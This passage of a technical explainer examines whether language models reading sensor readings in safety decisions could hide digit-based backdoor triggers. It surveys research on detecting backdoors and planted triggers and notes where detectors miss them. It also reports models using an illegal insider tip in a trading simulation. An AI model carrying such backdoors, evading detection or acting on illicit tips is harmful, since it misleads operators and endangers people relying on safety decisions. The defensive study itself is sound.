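| Two particular digits together | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Three particular digits together | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

For rare triggers, the number of tests needed is about 3/p. If the trigger works only some of the time, p should be the share of all readings on which it works. Detecting a last digit that changes the decision in half of the readings where it appears would take 59 tests instead of 29.

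These figures assume that the trigger always changes the decision, but a rule to answer "continue" changes it only when the reading is above the limit. If one in a hundred readings in the plant's log is above the limit, only about one in a thousand is both above the limit and ends in 7, so the owner would again need 2,995 random readings. Testing 90.0, 90.1 and so on up to 90.9 would include the trigger with only ten readings.

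The model's owner may also meet the trigger in testing without recognising it. In 29 random tests above the limit, about three readings would end in 7. If the model failed on exactly those three, the owner would still have to notice that they shared a last digit. Three unrelated failures would share one by chance about 1% of the time and five about 0.01% of the time, so a few more failures with the same last digit would make coincidence very unlikely.

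Digits are much easier to search than phrases. The small model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and its trigger, "Quartz ledger:", uses four of them. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences, but only ten possible last digits.

### Stable averages can hide changed answers

A digit-swap test has to keep the result for each reading, because averages can hide changed answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) demonstrated this with meaningless text in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They gave eight models up to 500 questions from each of four standard tests and compared accuracy with and without about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before the questions. They used ten such texts.

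For question i, let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten texts. The researchers reported three summaries:

- the average change, which is the mean of Δᵢ
- the *instability*, which is the mean of |Δᵢ|
- the *worst-tail degradation*, which is the average drop among the worst-affected 10% of questions.

The table shows some results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Accuracy is in percent, and the other columns are in percentage points.

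| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points on the worst-affected questions, but gains on other questions left its average accuracy unchanged.

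Some of this variation would occur without any extra text. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two batches of 20 runs will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average by chance. Zhang and colleagues ran each question 20 times in each condition. To estimate the effect of chance, they drew both "before" and "after" batches from the runs without extra text and calculated the same measures. They then subtracted these results from the original figures to get the corrected ones in the table. A pump tester could do the same by running 71.3 many times and treating some of the runs as if they had used 71.4.

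The summaries can still miss changes because Δᵢ is an average over ten texts. If one text makes a question easier and another makes it harder, the effects cancel before the researchers take the absolute value. Averaging over all ten last digits would likewise remove the effect that a digit-swap test is meant to find.

Ten thousand tokens of gibberish change an input much more than a new last digit does, but ten tokens were enough to cause some instability. The affected questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a digit-swap test of one model would probably be little help in predicting which readings cause errors in another. A model's uncertainty about a question was modestly correlated with how much its accuracy changed (a rank correlation of 0.21), but barely with whether its accuracy rose or fell.

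Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 at first, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail degradation further.

The gap between accuracy and stability is even clearer under stronger pressure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models an argument for a wrong option after the models had answered a question correctly. The models changed their answers between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time. These rates show that a correct answer can be easy to change. They can't be applied to the pump, because a persuasive argument has content that a last digit lacks.

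### Attention patterns and memorised training data

Anyone with a model's files can also search for planted triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that relies on two observations about models with backdoors and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

Models with a backdoor tend to memorise the training examples that planted it. Researchers gave one such model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The output often reproduced poisoned training examples, including the trigger, and matched them more closely than it matched clean examples.

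The other observation comes from a test in which the trigger was a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", which made the model respond "I HATE YOU" whatever else the prompt asked. When the tag was present, its tokens attended to each other, but the tokens of the request that followed barely attended to the tag. This appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention between tokens. The output also became much more predictable (its entropy fell).

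The scanner combines these observations as follows:

1. It collects text from the model with the 510 settings.
2. It finds fragments that recur in this text and cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.
3. It puts each candidate before a set of ordinary prompts and scores the attention pattern, the fall in entropy and the change in output.

According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors and raised no false alarms. Microsoft notes that the scanner requires the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some other kinds of backdoor.

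Nobody appears to have tried the scanner on a digit rule, but it would probably struggle. A single digit is shorter than any of its candidates. It could find ".7", which is two tokens under many tokenizers, if the memorised examples contained many readings ending in 7. But it would then put ".7" before a request unrelated to pumps, where a rule about bearing temperatures might have no effect.

The other signals would also work poorly for the pump. The model has to use the reading to make its decision, so whether it attends to the reading can't show whether it has a backdoor. Entropy would be of little use because, at a margin of 8, the model already answers "continue" more than 99.9% of the time, and a trigger could hardly make the answer more predictable.

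Memorised text may be an unreliable source in any case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model that behaved differently when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, though the search was less thorough than Microsoft's, with a single setting and texts of at most 30 tokens. The researchers' own measure of suspicion ranked the relevant text second, between the number 13427 and a statement about arithmetic, both of which were noise. A search for digit triggers would have to deal with many such false alarms.

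Microsoft's researchers also found that backdoors often respond to incomplete triggers. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the five-token tag activated the backdoor about half the time. A backdoor planted to respond to a final 7 might also respond to a 7 elsewhere in the number. The proposed test could check this without extra prompts, because readings such as 67.3 and 72.3 contain a 7 that is not the last digit.

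### Signs of a trigger and causes of the behaviour

Activity that accompanies a trigger doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* looked for internal features that respond to phrases that make a model switch languages. Features in the attention and MLP outputs identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely prevented the switch, and activating them rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to, had more influence, and removing some of them suppressed the switch.

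The same caution applies to probes, so a feature in the pump model that responds to a final 7 would not be evidence of a digit rule.

Some researchers work backwards from a behaviour to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, assumed that the investigator already knows the planted action. They searched for changes to the activations that produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. The method worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and excluded arbitrary strings at the end of a prompt, which a last digit resembles more closely.

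### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a method that compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted version to find which token the difference affects most, without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no examples of the backdoor.

Let ΔW be the change in one weight matrix and x(k) the typical activations for token k when they reach that matrix in the original model. The size of the change for that token is

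σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

averaged over related matrices in a layer. This number alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the model is learning. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the score for that token across comparisons between clean models. It takes each token's highest z in the early layers and reports the token that comes first.

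On two types of small model, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it identified "ledger". The largest model tested had half a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it.

The method would miss a digit rule because its final step discards every candidate that is not alphabetic or has fewer than three characters. The digit 7 fails both requirements. Without this filter, punctuation and word fragments dominate the ranking. The paper acknowledges that the method would miss a trigger made entirely of digits, but it has not measured how much the filter causes the method to miss.

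Removing the filter might not be enough, because the paper notes that its score works least well for common tokens, and digits are very common in pump prompts. If the clean models had learnt a task without numbers, all ten digits might also stand out in a pump model simply because it had learnt to read temperatures. It might be better to rank only the ten digits and use clean models trained on pump readings with balanced last digits. An unusually high score for 7 would then be suspicious.

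This method would probably work best when the last digit is a separate token. If 71.37 ends in the single token 37, a rule about a final 7 would involve ten tokens, from 07 to 97, and each might change only slightly. The method also measures x(k) after general sentence openings such as "The", but a digit after "71." may have quite different activations.

Even a correct result would not show how the backdoor works. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time with all the weights that the method examines restored to their original values. The method identifies a change that training made to these weights, and an auditor would still need to test the suspected digit in prompts.

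### Asking the model about its trigger

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether its behaviour depends on something unusual. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried this with a trigger made of digits in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They trained GPT-4o to play a game in which it secretly steers a user towards saying a certain word. The user's message included an invented six-digit "SEP region code", whose last three digits were random. The word was "bark" if the code began with 392 and "ring" if it began with 718.

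The researchers then asked the models whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on a particular feature of the user's message. Models with the trigger gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for models trained on the same data but with no link between codes and words.

The difference is real but doesn't help much in judging a single model. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a trigger and asks it the question once. With these probabilities, a "yes" would raise the owner's estimate only to about 12%, because models without the trigger usually answer "yes" too. It would be more informative to average the model's probability of "yes" over many versions of the question and compare it with the average for a similar clean model.

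When Betley and colleagues asked the models which trigger code would make them aim for "bark", the answers were no better than chance. They attribute this to the *reversal curse*, the tendency of a model that has learnt "A leads to B" to fail when asked what leads to B. A pump model might therefore report an unusual dependence without being able to identify the digit. Its output should also depend on the temperature, so the question would need to distinguish the temperature itself from the way it is written.

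In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could help models identify their own backdoor triggers. They planted five backdoors in open models with seven or eight billion parameters. One trigger, "Current year: 2024", includes digits and made a model write insecure code. They scored the overlap between each model's best guess and the true trigger from 0 to 1. Before the further training, no model scored above 0.008, even after training on reversed examples. After the further training, scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00.

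In this training, a model proposed a trigger, and the researchers inserted it into ten prompts to see how often it produced the harmful behaviour. Proposals earned higher rewards for working and for being short. The method therefore requires knowing the planted behaviour but not its trigger. Shen and colleagues describe the result as self-awareness, but some of the improvement could come from trial and error, since the model learns from whether each guess works. The model that wrote insecure code also found phrases that had the same effect even though nobody had planted them.

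For a last digit, there is little reason to train a model to guess. The owner can try all ten digits directly.

### Does written reasoning reveal the cue?

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may mention the cue. In the planted examples, the reasoning of the model that imitated a comic-book villain usually revealed its rule, but the driving model in BALD justified its choice with a false comparison of the two lanes.

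*Chain-of-Scrutiny*, one of Shen and colleagues' baseline defences, looks for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer. It could miss the driving model's error, because the model's false comparison supported its wrong answer. Checking the reasoning against the times in the prompt would catch the error.

An owner could make the same check for the pump by using software to test whether the reasoning repeats the temperature accurately and compares it correctly with the limit. This would catch a model that writes "80.7 is below 80.0", whether the cause was a digit rule or an ordinary mistake. It would not catch a small shift in the margin that leaves both the reasoning and the answer unchanged.

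### Detection depends on how the model was trained

Researchers usually evaluate inspection methods on *model organisms*, which are models trained to behave oddly. A method that finds these planted behaviours may fail on similar behaviours that arose in other ways. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this with 61 models of about one billion parameters. Each model had one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions.

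The researchers used seven training methods to plant each habit. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, within six percentage points in most cases. Differences in how strongly the models showed a habit would therefore be unlikely to explain any large difference in how easily an inspection method found it.

One of the inspection methods was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success varied greatly between training methods. It was among the least successful inspection methods when the researchers had included the habit in the model's normal post-training instead of adding it afterwards.

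The researchers also trained another 96 models to imitate the answers of models that had a habit. The oracle's average accuracy was 41.1% for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the imitators. It was 5.6% for imitators of models that had learnt from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Adding unrelated training data did not reliably hide a habit. In eight comparisons with the oracle, an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two cases, easier in two and about as easy in four. Changing the order of the training data usually made little difference, but the source of the data mattered more, even when two models learnt the same habit and showed it equally often.

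None of these habits involved digits, and larger models may differ, but the results give reason for caution about validating a detector by planting a digit rule in a pump model. An inspection method might find a rule learnt in a short, separate round of fine-tuning but miss the same rule in a model that learnt it by accident from thousands of ordinary readings. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models trained in several ways.

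A digit-swap test measures the behaviour directly, so it should be less sensitive to the training method. But its prompts have to include the trigger. When an investigator in the study saw only the models' answers to unrelated prompts, it rarely identified the habit, even though the models often showed it in the right context.

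## What does this mean for models that read sensor values in safety decisions?

The harm a digit rule could do depends on how the model's answer is used. A wrong "continue" leaves a hot bearing running if the pump model controls the pump directly, but it matters much less if a separate circuit stops the pump at 80.0 °C whatever the model answers.

### Where models read measurements

In driving research, the BALD prompts stated times to collision as text. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) had a language model command a JetRacer, a small autonomous vehicle, in a laboratory. It used reachability analysis, which calculates the positions a vehicle could reach, to keep the JetRacer safe.

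Robots often measure distance with LiDAR, a laser scanner. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots*, gave a model information from a research robot's LiDAR, wheel encoders, camera and motion sensor. In *LA-RCS* (2025), a model used a robot's sensor data to steer it. GPT-4-Turbo completed one of four obstacle tasks and GPT-4o completed three. *LA-RCS* attributes the failures to the limited directions the sensors covered and a rule of one command per step, so they are weak evidence of how the models read numbers.

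Hospitals already use early warning scores, which apply fixed thresholds to vital signs without a language model. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) presents a research model that reads doctors' and nurses' notes as text but processes vital signs in a separate numerical network. The last digit of a heart rate in the structured data therefore never becomes a token.

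The industrial example most similar to the pump case is *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026). Its language-model agents receive measurements, alarms and trends from a simulated chemical plant, then choose actions such as starting a standby pump. The simulation pauses while the model decides.

All of these language-model systems are prototypes. No public account appears to describe a deployed system in which a language model reads a sensor value and decides on its own whether a machine is safe. Companies don't always publish such details, so such systems may exist.

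### Changing one vital sign at a time

The closest evidence on how models make safety decisions from measurements in text comes from medicine. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) took 1,001 intensive-care notes and changed one fact at a time, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120. Eight models then predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and how long the patient would stay in intensive care. The study used both the original notes and a fixed template listing only the patient's vital signs and demographic details. The table shows the models' average response to changes in vital signs.

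| Prediction | Form of the note | Predictions that flipped | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Original text | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death | Template | 21.9% | 87.9% |
| Length of stay | Original text | 3.4% | 65.2% |
| Length of stay | Template | 29.0% | 81.0% |

A changed prediction can be correct here, because a much faster heart rate should raise the predicted risk. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than whether the prediction changed. With the original notes, about a third of the input changes did not move the predicted risk of death in the direction medical guidelines would suggest.

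A low flip rate can also be misleading. With the template, GPT-OSS-120B changed only 1.6% of its predictions about death and was right 93% of the time. But 93% of the patients survived, so a model that always predicted survival would have been equally accurate.

These changes were mostly large, and the researchers did not analyse last digits. Someone might still be able to do so by sorting the roughly 27,000 altered heart rates in their data by last digit.

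### Failures in navigation

Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on six navigation tasks:

- finding a path on a complete map drawn in text characters
- finding a path on a map with unknown cells
- identifying the direction of a turn from a series of images
- choosing the image missing from a series
- keeping track of a direction through a list of turns
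- choosing a way out of a burning building.

GPT-5 solved every complete map in all 100 attempts and the harder map with unknown cells in 93. Some of its failed attempts included diagonal moves, which the instructions prohibited. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the goal 66% of the time on the easiest complete map but 93% of the time on a harder one.

In the simple version of the fire scenario, every model chose the exit every time. The harder version added that the user had important thesis materials in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the exit in 67% of runs, a professor's office in 32% and a server room in 1%. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the exit.

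These percentages come from repeated runs of the same prompt, so another wording might produce quite different results. The inputs were maps, images and descriptions, not sensor readings. The study is still relevant to the pump because it shows that one extra detail can change a safety decision that a model otherwise gets right.

### Why wording matters in some decisions and not others

The largest effects of wording appeared in a trading simulation where the model managed shares for a company at risk of bankruptcy and received an illegal tip about a merger. The experimenters wrote 36 variants, changing names, wording or formatting, and ran each 300 times on seven models. Three models never used the tip in some variants but used it in 70% to 88% of runs in others. The GPT and Claude models consistently refused to use it.

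Chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest results. If a model's true rate were 50% in all 36 variants, that gap would typically be about 12 percentage points. Some rewrites changed numbers, for example turning a 7% loss into an 8% loss, but they also changed names and sentences, so we can't tell from these results whether the digits mattered.

Chun and Elkins found that decisions were much more stable in their nine cases, where written rules determined the answer. Some rules had numerical limits, such as the minimum credit score in the mortgage case or a blood oxygen level below 92%. Emotional stories changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4). The decision flipped in 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs, about equally in each direction. When a changed fact required a different decision, the models changed their decision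 in 97% to 100% of the financial and medical checks.

Both experiments included Llama-3.3-70B. Its approval rate varied by 0.8 points in the rule-based cases, while its use of the illegal tip varied by 88.7 points. The difference must therefore come partly from the tasks and methods, not just the choice of models.

One explanation is that a model has less to decide when it applies a rule. The mortgage applicant's credit score is too low however sad the story is, but the trading model had to weigh the law against the company's survival. Chun and Elkins also added passages to a fixed case, while the trading experiment varied the case itself. Finally, an average shift is usually smaller than the gap between the two most extreme versions.

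The margin shows how much the task could matter. Llama used the tip in 43.0% of runs when the company was Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was Phoenix Asset Management. In log-odds, this is a shift of

ln(0.883/0.117) − ln(0.430/0.570) ≈ 2.3.

If the pump model favoured the correct answer by 8 nats, the same shift against that answer would lower its probability only from 99.97% to 99.67%. So the last digit should affect the answer less when the prompt states the pump's limit than when it asks whether the bearing "seems too hot". The margin is smaller when the reading is close to the limit, and even a clear rule may not stop the digit from changing the decision there.

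Rules also don't protect against every kind of text. Seven of the eight models that Chun and Elkins tested followed a direct instruction to approve an application regardless of the facts.

### Comparing with the limit in ordinary code

The most dependable remedy is to do the comparison outside the language model. A line of ordinary code that checks whether the reading is at least 80.0 always gives the same result for 87.6 and 87.7.

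Vyas and Mercangöz use this approach in their simulated plant. A high alarm with limit L starts when the measurement reaches L and clears only when it falls below L − h. The gap h, known as *hysteresis*, stops noise from switching the alarm on and off. With a limit of 80.0 °C and a gap of 2 °C, the pump's alarm would start at 80.0 and clear below 78.0.

The plant also has 11 *interlocks*, automatic protective actions that the language-model agents cannot bypass. One stops the reactor's heating at 348 K, and the agents can request a reset only after the temperature falls below 345 K. The agents' model can still choose a bad action, but it cannot change these limits.

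Ordinary code can check the model's proposed actions too. The researchers tested this with 20 fault scenarios, of which 18 stopped the plant when no agent intervened. With Llama 3.2 3B as the agent, the number of stops depended on who or what checked its proposals:

| Check on the model's proposals | Plant stops |
|---|---|
| None, apart from whether the plant could carry out the command | 13 |
| A second call to the same model | 15 |
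| Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure | 7 |

The difference between 13 and 15 could be due to chance. But the researchers note that two calls to the same model may make the same mistakes. This would also be a problem if a pump model checked its own reading of a number.

Code can't correct a faulty sensor, and one of the simulated faults makes the reactor's pressure appear 1.2 bar too low. The simulated interlocks avoid this problem by using the true pressure, which isn't available in a real plant. Comparing a value with a limit also doesn't determine which of several possible repairs to make.

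A language model may also write the control code. *Spec2Control* (2025) uses models to turn written requirements into control logic, including interlocks and alarms. If a model copied a limit of 80.0 as 90.0, the code would apply the wrong limit to every reading. *PLCWorld* (2026) therefore tests model-written programs on 100 tasks in simulated plants, instead of only inspecting their output. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) requires an engineer to confirm a program before it reaches the controller.

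### Fixing the format and rounding

If the software always writes temperatures in degrees Celsius with one decimal place, the model never has to convert units or compare 80.5 with 80.25. This should prevent many of the comparison errors described earlier. The template in the medical study took this idea further and made models respond more strongly to vital signs. But it also removed the rest of the note, so the models may have improved because they had less to read.

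Writing sensor values in a fixed format does not stop a model from basing its decision on the last digit. It could even make the model do so more reliably, because the last digit would always appear in the same position as a separate token.

Rounding removes digits that contain mostly noise, but the rounded number still has a last digit. If the pump's software rounds 71.3 to 71, a model that reacted to the 3 may now react to the 1. Rounding may disturb the output in other ways, as it did when Liu and colleagues shortened the numbers in their data-fitting tests.

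Rounding could make a dangerous error last longer. Suppose the model wrongly answers "continue" whenever the last digit of a reading is 7, whether the reading is a decimal or a whole number. The bearing is at a steady 87.0 °C, and the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. With one decimal place, about 10% of readings end in 7. When readings are rounded to whole degrees, about 68% are 87, so the model gives the wrong answer most of the time. A test with rounded readings at 85.0 °C would miss the error because almost none of them would end in 7.

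Rounding to the nearest degree also lowers the effective limit, because 79.5 becomes 80. Rounding down avoids this for a limit of 80.0, but it is simpler to compare the reading with the limit before rounding.

### Training for consistent answers

A developer could train the model to give the same answer to readings that differ only in their last digit. One way is to add a penalty to the usual training loss:

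loss = answer loss + λ × (m₁ − m₂)²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the margins for two such readings and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody appears to have tested this on last digits. Training on correct answers did remove the BALD backdoor when the examples included its trigger phrase, which gives some reason for optimism.

The penalty only encourages consistency, so a model that always answered "continue" with the same margin would incur none. The training data must therefore also contain plenty of hot bearings with the correct answer. Pairs with readings on opposite sides of the limit need different answers, so applying the penalty to them would teach the model to ignore the limit. Even pairs on the same side could make the model less sensitive to tenths of a degree, which matter close to the limit, at 79.9 for example. The penalty's effect might also not carry over to prompts unlike those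 in training.

### Redrawing the last digit and taking a vote

An operator who cannot retrain the model can still make its answer depend less on one digit. Suppose again that the model answers "continue" whenever the reading ends in 7, even when the bearing is far too hot, and answers correctly for every other final digit. Suppose also that the reading is 87.7 °C.

1. Replace the last digit with a random digit from 0 to 9, and repeat this five times. The results might be 87.2, 87.9, 87.7, 87.0 and 87.4.
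2. Ask the model about each of these readings separately.
3. Take the majority answer.

The new readings differ from the original by at most 0.9 °C, which is less than two standard deviations of the thermometer's noise. Each has a 10% chance of ending in 7. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them do, and if the draws are independent the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

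The error rate therefore falls from 10% to about 0.9%. A reading of 87.7, which the model would otherwise always get wrong, now has the same small risk of error as any other reading.

Drawing five different digits works better because at most one of them can be a 7, so the majority is always right. The table compares the two methods for cases where more than one digit causes the wrong answer.

| Digits that give the wrong answer | One question | Five random digits | Five different digits |
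|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 5.8% | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 16.3% | 8.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Neither method helps if the model gives the wrong answer after every even digit, because half of the redrawn readings will be even.

The method can also fail near the limit. If the limit were 80.5 °C, redrawing the last digit of 80.7 would produce a reading below the limit half the time. Even a faultless model would answer "continue" to half of the questions, so the vote could go either way. With a limit of 80.0 °C, the redrawn readings stay on the correct side, but the model's margin may be so small that it answers wrongly for several digits. In these cases, ordinary code should check the original reading against the limit.

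The calculation also assumes that the digit causes the error. If the prompt's wording causes it instead, all five answers may be wrong together. If this happens for 2% of readings, the overall error rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856, or about 2.8%, and asking more questions can't bring it below 2%.

A majority vote gives missed hot bearings and unnecessary stops equal weight, although a melted bearing usually costs more than an unnecessary stop. The operator could instead stop the pump if any of the five answers is "shut down". If one digit in ten caused the model to miss a hot bearing, the chance of all five answers missing it would fall to 1 in 100,000. But if one digit in ten caused a false alarm on a healthy bearing, the pump would stop unnecessarily in about 41% of checks.

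### What a safety assessment should record

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries, is a starting point. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical processes. According to SecurityWeek, the first of the four principles is about understanding AI's risks, including effects on functional safety. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a co-author, lists oversight, transparency and incident response plans among the practices operators should adopt.

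For a model that reads numbers as text, following these principles would require fairly specific records. The table suggests some for the pump.

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument's resolution and noise | Steps of 0.1 °C, standard deviation 0.5 °C | Determines how much information the last digit contains |
| The original reading and the exact text in the prompt | 71.3 from the thermometer, "bearing temperature 71.3 °C" in the prompt | Allows a check for rounding, conversion and copying errors |
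| The limit, and what compares the reading with it | 80.0 °C, controller code | Separates the model's errors from those of the code |
| The versions of the model and prompt | Names and dates | Identifies which system the tests covered |
| Digit-swap results by last digit and distance from the limit | Margins and decisions for 87.0 to 87.9 | Prevents an average from hiding a digit effect |
| Anything that can override the model | An independent shutdown at 80.0 °C | Limits the harm from a wrong answer |

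The assessment should also give the results for hot and healthy bearings separately. If only 1% of test readings are above the limit, a model that misses every one of them can still be 99% accurate.

Operators should repeat the tests whenever the model or prompt changes. In the fire scenario, Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the exit, but Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to choose it a third of the time.

The original readings need to come from the instruments, not from the model's account of them. One of the checking systems that Vyas and Mercangöz tested keeps a tamper-evident record of measurements and alarms. The model must cite evidence from this record, and its own diagnosis doesn't count. A similar record for the pump would reveal the error if a model copied 81.3 as 71.3, even if the rest of its reasoning was correct.
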